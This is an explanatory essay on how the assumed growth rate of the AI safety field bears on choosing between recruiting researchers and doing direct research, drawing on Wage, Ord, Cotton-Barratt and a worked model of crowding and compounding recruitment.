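# How the assumed growth rate of the AI safety field shapes the choice between field-building and direct research

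## The choice between recruiting researchers and doing research

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The field is young and small. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Someone who wants to help can work on the problem directly or work on increasing the number of people who do. Which is better depends partly on how fast the field will grow, but people who agree that it is growing fast have drawn opposite conclusions about which to choose.

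A machine-learning engineer with one year to give could spend it on an experiment, such as testing whether current methods for catching deceptive behaviour in language models still work on larger models. Or she could run a course for forty graduate students, hoping that one or two of them make a career of safety research. The experiment yields one research-year, meaning one person's research for one year, straight away. The course yields no research during that year but possibly a great deal afterwards.

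By a simple calculation, the course is much the better choice. Matt Putz made this calculation for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and through which many people came to AI safety. If a career lasts 40 years, a year of recruiting needs only a 1-in-40 chance of attracting one equally capable young person to match a year of one's own work. Putz thought that figure too optimistic and suggested something like 1 in 10, which still looked achievable, and he invited others to find the flaw in the argument. Either figure is a break-even recruitment rate, meaning the number of added recruits per year at which a year of field-building equals a year of direct research.

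Matt Wage had gone further in *The haste consideration* (2012), an essay for 80,000 Hours. He compared two plans. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the second, you spend those two years persuading someone at least as effective as you to take up the work, and then stop. Your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done, so two years of persuasion match the whole of your remaining career. This holds even if you would have used that career to recruit ten people, because your recruit is by assumption as good as you and would recruit ten people too.

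Wage's argument is valid, but it depends on his stipulations that two years are enough and that the recruit would not otherwise have done similar work. A counterfactual recruit is someone who would not have entered the field without the programme that gets the credit. If the engineer's best student was going to apply to safety organisations anyway, her course gained the field perhaps a few months of that student's time, and the 40-year career should not be counted as part of the gain.

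### Field-building, direct work and the overlap

Field-building is work that increases the number or skill of people working on AI safety. Some writers call it movement building or capacity-building. According to 80,000 Hours, it includes courses, fellowships that pair newcomers with mentors, university groups, career advice, conferences, shared offices and grantmaking to fund all of these. Direct work addresses the safety problem itself, mainly through research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and on other ways of making AI systems safe.

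Many activities combine research with recruiting researchers. A professor who supervises a student's paper helps produce research and may also train a future researcher. Policy work can also build the field while pursuing its direct aims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a bill that set off wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first encounter with AI governance.

Research can also be a way of recruiting. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued this in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), a paper for the Global Priorities Project, because good research shows outsiders that there is productive work to do and that the people doing it take it seriously. Cotton-Barratt thought this may be one of the most effective forms of movement building in an area without a track record. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, holds that research and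 capacity-building complement each other and that researchers should spend more of their time on capacity-building. His remarks appear in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

So the choice is more about how people spend their hours than about their job titles. The engineer can take on two students and still run her experiment, but the afternoons she spends on their drafts leave less time for her own work.

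### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of the field is the yearly percentage increase in its size, usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person working full time, so two people who each give half their week make one FTE. Staff are easier to count than FTEs, but a headcount can overstate the work done in the field. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a researcher who works there replied that maybe a quarter of that bears specifically on the governance of very advanced AI. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out academics who do safety research outside any safety organisation.

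Because growth compounds, a field that grows at a yearly rate r doubles after N years, where (1 + r)^N = 2. Solving for N gives N = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

| Growth rate | Doubling time | A field of 100 FTEs after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 259 |
| 21% a year | 3.6 years | 673 |
| 40% a year | 2.1 years | 2,893 |

The 21% growth rate is McAleese's estimate for technical safety research, from a curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. After a decade, a field growing 40% a year would be eleven times as large as one that started at the same size and grew 10% a year.

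Tomasik points out in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* that the same formula turns Wage's argument into a growth rate. If N is the number of years it takes you to recruit another person like yourself, then r is your yearly rate of return on recruiting. Wage's figure of two years gives a return of about 41% a year.

### Growth that would happen anyway and growth that somebody causes

Nobody can tell from a growth rate alone why the field is growing, and the engineer needs to know why.

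Economists call growth exogenous if it would happen whatever present field-builders do, as when a new AI system makes headlines and a few of the students it worries look for jobs in safety. They call growth endogenous if it comes from people already in the field, who teach, mentor and persuade others, so that one recruit now leads to more later.

Suppose that a field of 100 researchers is growing at 21% a year, and that the engineer's course adds one person, who stays for good. If all the growth is independent of effort, the field has 674 researchers after ten years instead of 673. If the growth instead comes entirely from members, each of whom brings in an average of 0.21 new people a year, the extra recruit brings in others who also recruit, and the field has 680 researchers after ten years. The field's growth curve looks almost the same in both cases, even though the engineer's year added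 nearly seven times as many researchers in the second.

Nuño Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2021) builds a related distinction into a model. Economists who study how a state should save and spend usually take its population as given, but a social movement can recruit. Sempere's equation for the size of a movement therefore has one term for the change that occurs without recruitment work, as people die or lose interest and ideas spread by themselves, and another for the recruits that labour and money bring in. Philip Trammell, who mentored the project, strongly suspected that the spontaneous change is negative, so that a movement left alone shrinks. That was a guess about movements in general, but AI safety has since had a great deal of free publicity. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth since 2017 to public interest in AI and much of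 it to active field-building. A real field will nearly always have both kinds of change at once, and the argument is about how much each contributes.

A further complication is that growth eventually stops. Tomasik illustrates this with an invented series of yearly totals that runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more years. Early on, the total roughly doubles every year, so a one-year head start looks like a return of almost 100%. But if growth would have reached the ceiling anyway, the head start only moves the curve one year earlier. The series loses its opening 1 and gains another 50 at the end, so for someone who cares about the whole period, the sum rises by only 5.5%, from 884 to 933.

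Tomasik allows an important exception. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, arrives while the curve is still steep, the size of the movement at that moment is what matters. If AGI had arrived in the fifth year of the series, the head start would have given the movement a size of 24 instead of 14.

### Diminishing returns, timelines and the discount rate

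Extra labour tends to add less value the more of it there is. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, illustrates this with malaria nets, which go to places that need them less as their number grows. In research, the early arrivals can take the most promising problems, and some work has to proceed in stages, so a hundred people cannot finish in a month what ten would finish in a year. A simple model sets a year's output equal to the year's input raised to a power η, the returns exponent, which lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice as much. One more researcher then adds half as much in a field of 400 as in a field of 100, so anyone who expects the field to become large has a reason to value research done while it is small. Recruitment also has diminishing returns, because the people who are easiest to persuade tend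 to join early. Returns may even be negative. Cotton-Barratt (2017), in a foreword to the earlier paper, wrote that for some problems the best community may be quite small, since extra people can hinder coordination among those best placed to contribute.

Timelines are beliefs about when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Timelines matter here because they limit how long a recruit can be useful. Putz's 40-year career assumes that human research will still matter for 40 years. If the critical period is four years away and a newcomer needs one year of training, the career shrinks to three years, and the break-even chance of finding a recruit rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 3. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026),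 a research note, considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A field that grew at 21% a year from the end of 2026 would reach 1.2 times its starting size by the first date, 5.6 times by the second and 37 times by the third. Compounding has little effect by 2027, but by 2045 it outweighs nearly every other factor, unless the field reaches a limit on its size first.

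The research discount rate is how much less a research-year is worth for each year of delay. At 20%, a research-year that begins next year is worth 0.8 of one that begins today, and one that begins in five years is worth 0.33. The engineer's course would therefore have to produce three research-years starting in five years to match her experiment. The rate can also be negative. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research needs more capable models to study, or concepts that nobody has yet, may value later research more. At minus 20%, a research-year that begins in five years is worth 2.5 of today's. People rarely state such preferences about timing, but Tomasik quotes one from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, who would very likely have taken $10 million at once over $20 million in five years. Tomasik converts this to a discount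 rate of roughly 15% a year, or 10% after allowing for what the money could have earned on the stock market.

A discount rate often includes other assumptions. If the engineer sets a high rate because she expects the field to be crowded later, the rate already accounts for diminishing returns. If she sets it high because AGI may come first, it already accounts for her timelines. Counting either factor again would bias the comparison towards research.

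### The puzzle

Some arguments for recruiting first assume that the field will grow fast. If it can double every few years, early recruiting benefits from every later doubling, and a year of recruiting now may produce many years of research by the time it is most needed. An engineer who accepts this should run a course for new researchers instead of doing research.

Other people expect the same growth but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the field is short of researchers now but won't be in a few years, when it will have several times as many. One more recruit will then be one among thousands, while one more good experiment, done now while there are few, may determine what those thousands study. On this view, the engineer should get on with her research.

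Raising the assumed growth rate from 10% to 40% can make advocates of both recruiting and research more confident, so the rate alone can't settle which of the two a particular engineer should do in a given year. Part of the disagreement is about what causes growth. The argument for recruiting requires growth that depends on effort, while the argument for research is strongest when newcomers would arrive anyway. This may not explain the whole disagreement, because two people could agree on the causes and still differ over how quickly returns diminish or how much time is left. The age of the field also matters. Cotton-Barratt concluded that effects on growth are a key consideration for young movements and that direct work is usually better in relatively mature ones, but a field that doubles every 3.6 years may not stay young for long.

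There are four main positions on whether to recruit researchers or do research. Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, recommended growing the effort first and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. Others favour doing research now, because the field is growing and early work has the most influence on what it becomes. Sempere and Trammell treat the choice as a scheduling problem of how much labour and money should go to recruitment and to direct work at each date. Some people with short timelines think that new recruits will arrive too late to help. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who took up AI safety in the coming year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability.

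## How a growth rate changes the comparison: a worked calculation

Growth has two opposite effects on the value of a recruit. It crowds the field, which lowers that value, but it may also turn one recruit into several, which raises it. The small model here quantifies both effects. It is an original illustration, not a published estimate, although most of its parts have precedents.

### The model

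A field has N0 people today and grows at a continuous rate g, so after s years it has N0 × e^(gs) people. Growth of 21% a year corresponds to g = ln 1.21 = 0.191. Each year the field produces N^η units of research, where N is its size that year and η is the returns exponent. Research counts equally whenever it is done before a deadline T, after which human safety research no longer makes a difference.

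The N^η term comes from the economics of innovation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of estimating a standard equation in which the rate of technical progress depends on the existing stock of ideas and on current research effort raised to a power. A power below 1 represents the difficulty of dividing research among many people working at once, which economists call stepping on toes. This calculation sets η to 0.3, Cook and Corlouer's guess for research spending in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). At 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 23%.

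The unit of account is a present research-year, meaning what one additional researcher would add to the field's output this year.

### Crowding works like a discount rate

Suppose first that all growth is independent of effort. One more researcher in year s adds η × N^(η−1) to that year's output. By then N has grown by a factor of e^(gs), so the extra researcher adds e^(−(1−η)gs) times as much as one would today.

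This formula is a discount factor, so growth independent of effort acts as a discount rate of (1−η)g on research, even if everyone involved is perfectly patient. With growth of 21% and η at 0.3, the rate is 0.7 × 0.191 = 0.133, so a research-year loses about 12.5% of its value for each year of delay. At that growth rate, a field of 100 people reaches 673 in ten years. Its yearly output rises by 77%, but an extra person in the tenth year adds only 26% as much as an extra person now. For crowding alone to justify a discount rate of 20% a year, the field would have to grow by about 38% a year. Anyone who uses 20% and expects slower growth needs a further reason, such as the chance that AGI comes first.

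If a recruit starts immediately and stays until the deadline, these shrinking contributions add up to (1 − e^(−(1−η)gT)) / ((1−η)g). For a deadline ten years away, the sum is 5.5 present research-years, and it never exceeds 7.5, however distant the deadline. Putz's 40-year career would be worth 40 research-years in a field that isn't growing, but it is worth 7.5 in this one.

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt made the same assumption about money, that other people's future contributions stay the same whatever you do, and called it "unresponsive funding". Cotton-Barratt expected it to be roughly right but saw that it could fail in either direction, since work in an area can attract new funders or persuade existing ones that there is less left to do. The same is true of recruits, who may bring in friends or take posts that would otherwise have gone to equally good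 applicants.

### Recruits who recruit

Now suppose that all growth depends on effort, and that each member, old or new, brings in an average of g people a year. After s years, one recruit has added e^(gs) people to the field, including herself. Crowding still applies, so each of them is worth e^(−(1−η)gs). Their combined value is e^(ηgs), which increases with time.

In this model, a recruit who makes the field 1% larger today keeps it 1% larger for good. Output stays about 0.3% higher than it would have been, and because output is growing, that 0.3% amounts to more research each year. At 21% growth, the recruit and her successors number 6.7 people by the tenth year. Each then adds as much as 0.26 of a research-year today, for a combined 1.77. Their total contribution up to the deadline is (e^(ηgT) − 1) / (ηg).

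A year of direct research yields one research-year, so the break-even recruitment rate is one divided by the value of a recruit.

| Deadline | Value of a recruit, growth independent of effort | Value of a recruit, growth depends on effort | Break-even rate, growth independent of effort | Break-even rate, growth depends on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.18 | 0.074 |
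| 30 years | 7.4 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.013 |

Suppose the engineer expects her course to have a 1 in 10 chance of producing one counterfactual recruit, while her experiment is worth 1 research-year. With a deadline three years away, she should do the experiment whatever the cause of the field's growth, because the course is worth only 0.25 or 0.33 research-years. With ten years left, the choice depends on the cause. The course is worth 0.55 research-years if newcomers would arrive anyway and 1.35 if recruits bring in more recruits. With thirty years left, those values are 0.74 and 8. If she instead expects one full counterfactual recruit, the course is worth more than the experiment in every case.

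The source of growth changes the value of a recruit by a factor of 1.3 over three years and nearly 11 over thirty. The difference is smaller over three years because crowding and recruitment have little time to compound.

Nobody has a good measurement of η for AI safety, and *Estimating Idea Production* is about whole technologies. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on research input, mostly for the United States and other rich countries, which range from about 0.1 to 0.85. Over three years, the choice of η hardly matters, since the two sources of growth differ by a factor of about 1.3 anywhere in that range. Over thirty years, the factor is 7 at the bottom of the range and 39 at the top. A low η makes crowding worse and also removes most of what a growing line of recruits could add.

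### What a higher growth rate does

The first table holds growth at 21%. The next one varies it and keeps η at 0.3.

| Growth rate | 10 years, independent of effort | 10 years, depends on effort | 30 years, independent of effort | 30 years, depends on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7.3 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47 |
| 21% a year | 5.5 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 40% a year | 3.8 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 195 |

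With no growth, a recruit is worth 10 research-years over ten years and 30 over thirty under either theory of growth. Faster growth lowers that value if newcomers would have come anyway and raises it if existing members bring them in. Over ten years, going from 10% to 40% growth nearly doubles the break-even rate in the independent case, from 0.14 to 0.26, and cuts it by a third in the member-driven case, from 0.086 to 0.058. Advocates of research and advocates of recruiting can therefore both find support in the same forecast.

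A similar reversal appears in a paper on a related question. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared safety work that helps if human-level AI arrives within twenty years with work that helps if it arrives in the fifty years after that. One model held other people's future work fixed. Under that assumption, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, largely because fewer people would ever get to work on it. The other model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total done so far remained a 1% increase permanently. This made extra work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. The multiples deserve little trust because the inputs were median guesses from five to eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the reversal came from changing the assumption about how present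 work affects future work. Cotton-Barratt regarded the two models as deliberate errors in opposite directions and put the truth somewhere between them.

If members cause only part of the field's growth, a recruit is worth less than one might guess. Let φ be the share of growth that members cause; the rest happens without them. A recruit's line of successors then grows at φg, and its yearly value changes at a rate of (φ + η − 1)g. With η at 0.3, that rate is positive only if members cause more than 70% of growth. Below that share, crowding reduces the line's value faster than recruitment adds to it. If members cause half of the growth, a recruit is worth 8.3 research-years over ten years and 18 over thirty. The thirty-year value is 7.4 if members cause none of the growth and 80 if they cause all of it. The midpoint is about 44, so someone confident that field-builders caused half of the growth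 can't just average the two.

The value of g also depends on who counts as being in the field. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new area, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Counting only staff at dedicated safety organisations gives a narrow count. If academics who work on closely related problems also crowd the engineer's research, the formula should use the growth rate of the whole group, which may well be lower.

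### When crowding has a different form

If η equals 1, an extra researcher adds as much in a field of ten thousand as in a field of ten. The discount rate (1−η)g is then zero, so growth independent of effort gives no reason to prefer early research. Whatever the forecast for that growth, a recruit is worth exactly T research-years, as in Putz's calculation. Growth that depends on effort matters more than before because no discount offsets the multiplication, and a recruit is then worth 30 research-years over ten years.

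The comparison also depends, less obviously, on why returns diminish. The term N^η makes each person's work count for less when more people work in the same year. That fits a field in which researchers get in one another's way or must wait for one another's results. Returns could also diminish because a field gradually uses up its easy problems. In that case, the total stock of research by the deadline is what matters, and the last research-year before the deadline adds as much to it as the first.

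Cotton-Barratt's work on timing uses a version of this. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, to within several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. One more unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is the total people will have spent by the time they need the solution. In a separate essay, he extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. Suppose a field has about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000, and the harder problems are no more valuable. Researchers who solve the easiest problems first will then get about the same benefit from each doubling of their total effort. This pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

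Ignoring past work, a field of 600 people with a deadline ten years away does 6,000 research-years of work if it doesn't grow. If it grows 21% a year, it does about 18,000, and with logarithmic returns each extra research-year is worth a third as much. The same reduction applies to the engineer's experiment this year and her recruit's experiments in year nine. So if the growth is independent of effort, the recruit is still worth 10 times the experiment, the break-even rate stays at 0.10, and the choice between research and recruiting doesn't change.

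So diminishing returns alone don't show that a growing field makes research urgent. The returns must diminish within each year, or early work must have some special importance. AI safety probably has crowding both within each year and over time, though this is an empirical question. Mentors' time and access to large models are scarce in any given year, while a good idea can't be discovered again once somebody has published it.

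### A ceiling on the size of the field

There are other reasons to doubt the figure of 80 research-years over thirty years. Growth of 21% a year for thirty years would turn 600 people into about 183,000. Tomasik tests this kind of reasoning on the past. If an activist movement had grown by 50% a year from 1975, its members could have argued that a year of work in 1975 was worth almost 200,000 such years in 2005, which is hard to believe except for a handful of founders. Effective altruism's growth has already slowed, from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% a year in 2018–2020, according to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*.

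Cotton-Barratt's paper on movement growth for the Global Priorities Project shows what a recruit is worth if the field will eventually level off at a size nobody can change. Let f(N0) be the number of people the field now adds each year. One extra recruit puts the field where it would otherwise have been 1/f(N0) of a year later. If growth comes from members, everything afterwards also happens that much sooner: the whole growth curve moves forward. The gain by the deadline is the area between the old curve and the new one, which is

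(N(T) − N0) / f(N0) person-years.

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra members bring the movement's growth forward by one day, which is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 25 years of work per extra member. With a ceiling of 20,000, the value of an extra member falls to 2.5 years, and with a ceiling of 10 million, it rises to 2,500 years.

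For a field nearer the size of AI safety, let N0 be 600 and the ceiling 6,000. Let the growth rate start from a basic 20% a year and fall in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The field is at a tenth of its ceiling, so it now adds 0.2 × 600 × 0.9 = 108 people a year, and one extra recruit moves the growth curve forward by a little over three days. The gain from that recruit can't exceed 5,400 / 108 = 50 person-years, and it reaches only 19 after ten years, when the field has about 2,700 people.

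Most of those 50 person-years of work fall in years when the field is crowded. With η at 0.3, they are worth at most 18 present research-years. The same field without a ceiling would give 84 over thirty years. Over three years the ceiling makes almost no difference (3.1 research-years against 3.3), because the field is still far below it.

Even the lower figures assume that a recruit moves the whole growth curve forward, which is true only if she represents progress at every stage, from people who have barely heard of the field to people about to join. Cotton-Barratt gives the counterexample of persuading ten people who already think of themselves as almost members to fill in the membership form. This adds ten members but leaves fewer people about to join, and Cotton-Barratt thought the value of such outreach might need to be discounted by up to a factor of ten. The gain could also be much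 smaller if growth comes from outside causes, such as news about a technology, because a recruit then does little to make others join sooner.

A recruiting effort might also change the size a field eventually reaches. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a controversial campaign brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 that is heading for a million, and puts off 1% of those who might have joined. That 1% is 100 people at the movement's present size, fewer than the campaign recruits, but 10,000 at its full size. Twenty years after the movement levels off, the campaign has prevented more than twice as much work as it added.

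### What the model leaves out

In the model, a recruit starts research on the first day. If she instead needs two years of training, and growth is independent of effort, she misses the two years when the field is least crowded, which lowers her value by 1.8 research-years whatever the deadline. With a deadline thirty years away, her value falls from 7.4 to 5.6, which is a tolerable loss. With a deadline three years away, it falls from 2.5 to 0.7, so even recruiting one person with certainty would be worth less than a year of research. The view that people with short timelines should stop recruiting rests on this arithmetic.

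Recruits may also leave the field. Tomasik proposes discounting one's own future years by the chance of becoming disillusioned, and the same reasoning applies to a recruit. If 10% of recruits leave each year, the value of a recruit in the independent case falls from 5.5 to 3.8 for a ten-year horizon and from 7.4 to 4.2 for a thirty-year horizon. The effort-dependent figures need no adjustment if the new recruit is no more likely to leave than anyone else, because a measured growth rate already accounts for departures.

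If the recruit does half as much good research as the engineer, the break-even rate doubles. The model also overstates the benefit of recruiting, because members of its field recruit in their spare time without doing any less research. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Ord guessed that a movement would grow best if it spent perhaps half of its time on its actual work. If recruits spend the other half finding successors, the 13.5 research-years over ten years fall to 6.7, not far above the 5.5 for a recruit who finds nobody.

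All these corrections make recruiting look worse. The last omission, which may be the largest, is that the model doesn't let this year's research improve next year's. Correcting it also makes recruiting look worse. The equation that Erdil and colleagues survey allows for such an effect, because existing ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. Ord describes two ways in which early work could matter more than its share of the total. One is course setting, since a field heading in the wrong direction gains more from finding out sooner. The other is serial depth, the number of stages that some research has to go through one after another. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of anything else on his list.

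The model does show how large an effect of this kind would have to be. One recruit to a field of 600 raises its output by 0.3/600, or 0.05 per cent. An experiment that made all 600 researchers, and everyone who joined them over the next ten years, 0.05 per cent more productive would be worth 13.5 research-years, as much as a recruit whose successors go on recruiting. Most experiments surely do much less. But a year of research that gave the field a better method, or led a few dozen people to drop a bad one, could easily do more.

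## The case for growing the field first

People who would grow the field first usually give two reasons. An hour of recruiting can lead to many hours of work later, and research done long before anyone needs it often turns out to be about the wrong thing. In his essay for 80,000 Hours, Matt Wage relies only on the first.

### Two years against the rest of a career

Wage argued that resources for improving the world are worth far more if you have them sooner. He compared two years spent persuading others with the rest of a career, and assumed that most people, if they were strategic about it, could find a recruit at least as good as themselves in less than two years. If those two years achieve as much as everything you would have done afterward, they are worth more than any later two years, which are only part of that career.

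Wage therefore advised people to consider carefully what they would do in the first few years of a career, and to treat years of study with no altruistic work as a major drawback.

The only empirical claim here is that two years are enough for a doubling, which amounts to growth of about 41% a year. At that rate, one person would become about a million in 40 years. Wage's conclusion depends only on the first doubling taking less than two years.

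Even if Wage was right about individuals, a whole movement would grow more slowly than this because its members have other things to do. If two years of recruiting work produced one recruit, the movement would grow by about 22% a year if members spent half their time recruiting, and by about 10% if they spent a fifth. Growth of 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical safety research, would take nearly half of every member's time if members caused all of it. The field surely spends less than that on recruiting, so either recruiting has been faster than Wage supposed or many people joined without being recruited.

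Wage also assumed that the recruit would not otherwise have entered the field and is at least as good as the recruiter. Suppose the engineer spends two years recruiting one person, who is half as good as she is and had an even chance of entering the field anyway. On average, such a recruit adds a quarter of the work the engineer would do in the same time, or the equivalent of 9.5 years of her work over the remaining 38 years of a career. That is far less than the 38 years Wage's conclusion requires, but far more than the two years of research she gave up, which is the relevant comparison when she decides what to do next.

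The assumption that the recruit stays is less safe. It doesn't bias Wage's own comparison, because you might drop out too. But the engineer would do her two years of research now, while most of her recruit's work is decades away. If a recruit has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the expected 9.5 years fall to about 2.5, and recruiting is only slightly better than direct research. At 20% a year it is worse, even before any allowance for crowding.

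Recruits can also stay in a movement but stop being useful to the person who recruited them. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, describes how many members of effective altruism kept their old priorities and complained when the movement's leaders changed theirs. The commenter AGB replied that this was no reason to avoid recruiting. In AGB's example, you can spend 2015 either working on cause P or recruiting, which produces two years of work by people as good as you. By 2020 you think cause Q is ten times as important, but only a quarter of your recruits have moved to it with you. Their half-year on Q is worth five years on P, and you gave up only one year on P to recruit them.

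The essay's author accepted much of this but still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty. Recruits change their minds only a little, and people who spend the year persuading others have less time to think and become more attached to the ideas they promote. The author also found that each recruiter's returns fall quickly, because best friends are much easier to persuade than other friends, and everyone is harder to persuade once the recruiter leaves university. The author therefore advised some students to spend about a month of full-time work on recruiting and others a year.

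### Research that comes too early

Ord added the second reason in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked when people should do the various kinds of work that reduce existential risks, which are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Ord's example is someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may later become clear that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. In any of these cases she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem better. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done at once was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Later events give his worry some support.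 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so when Ord wrote in 2014 nobody could have studied the systems that many safety researchers now work on.

Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. Ord listed four effects that favour starting soon. Two of them, course setting and serial depth, came up in the worked calculation. The third is self-improvement. A student who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50, and an organisation that makes itself less likely to collapse benefits for as long as it lasts. The fourth is growth, which Ord expected could run at double-digit rates until a movement had reached the people most naturally interested, and would then level off. Before that point, he wrote, an hour of movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later work.

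Ord concluded that people should put more effort into growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and turn more to research on specific risks in later decades. Career advice would shift from movement building to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

All of this assumed that there was plenty of time. Ord took his horizon from a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among a subgroup of top AI researchers it was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. For one hour to compound into a hundred over that period, it has to grow by 14% to 20% a year, which fits his phrase about double digits. For research to be worth ten times as much at the end of the period as at the beginning, its value has to rise by 7% to 10% a year,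 which is a research discount rate of minus 7% to minus 10%. If both effects build up steadily, a shorter horizon shrinks them a great deal:

| Time left | Later hours from one early hour of growth work | Value of research now, if research at the end is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 35 years | 100 | 0.10 |
| 12 years | 5 to 9 | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| 3 years | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.76 to 0.82 |

With three years left, field-building has little time to compound, and research done now loses little by being done early. Self-improvement also becomes less valuable because there is less time to benefit from it. Serial depth becomes more urgent because research that has to go through several stages must start immediately to finish in time.

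Ord also gave little weight to crowding. He mentioned that labour applied in parallel has diminishing returns, but only as a reason to start some research early. In the worked calculation, if the field grows by 21% a year, a research-year loses about 12.5% of its value for each year of delay. That is more than the 7% to 10% a year that research gains in Ord's picture from a clearer view of the problem. Someone who accepts both figures should prefer research now to research later, although recruiting might still be better than either.

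Ord thought that recruiting escapes nearsightedness because money, influence and committed people are general-purpose resources, which can go wherever they turn out to be needed. The engineer's experiment on deceptive behaviour may answer a question that nobody is asking in ten years, but her student can move on to another. This is a good argument for recruiting people who are willing to change questions. It is weaker if recruits become as fixed in their views as effective altruism's members apparently did.

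Ord's caveats allow for a fair amount of early research. Some research has to come first to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Some may be needed to give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members. Ord valued all this early research because it helps with course setting, self-improvement and growth. He also warned against growing as fast as possible, because rapid growth could dilute a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse.

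### Looking back after twelve years

By this timetable, the decade for growth ended in 2024. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who picks out posts for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, featured *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* again and asked whether its advice had been right. He polled readers on whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade "at the expense of research".

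A few of those who answered gave reasons. Mjreard thought that the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had several times drained resources from programmes that were producing growth, but was reluctant to second-guess what had been a marked success. Ulf Graf wished that effective altruists had supported something like the School for Moral Ambition, which had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer was based largely on a belief that people who expect dangerous AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. These few opinions concern effective altruism as a whole, so they are little evidence of whether AI safety in particular had too many researchers or too few recruiters.

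Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. That median is almost the same as the survey's 2040, so the horizon has shrunk to twelve years mainly because time has passed. At the growth rates implied by Ord's earlier estimate, an hour of movement building now yields between five and nine hours by 2038, instead of a hundred.

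He still thinks that people undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students in AI safety. Most of these lose to quicker options over the next three years alone. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a project that needs five years keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after considering them. In a comment on *Propose a debate topic*, an earlier forum thread, he complained that effective altruists had gone beyond hedging against early AI and were making "a full-on bet" on it.

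Ord's evidence is a set of successes. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. AI governance was an unfamiliar phrase when Allan Dafoe explained it to him about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both cases show that compounding can happen, but each took a decade or more, and Ord doesn't count the movements founded at the same time that failed.

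But Ord has also argued that direct work is more valuable now because AI safety is probably more neglected than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project comes too late. In 2014 he had treated direct work mainly as something that could wait.

### Young movements and mature ones

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper for the Global Priorities Project offers a way to tell when growth should stop being the priority. His model plots people by awareness, meaning how much they know about the movement, and inclination, meaning how favourably they see it, or would if they knew more. The movement consists of people high on both. When an idea is new, nearly everyone has low awareness, and the movement grows as people learn about it and some like what they learn.

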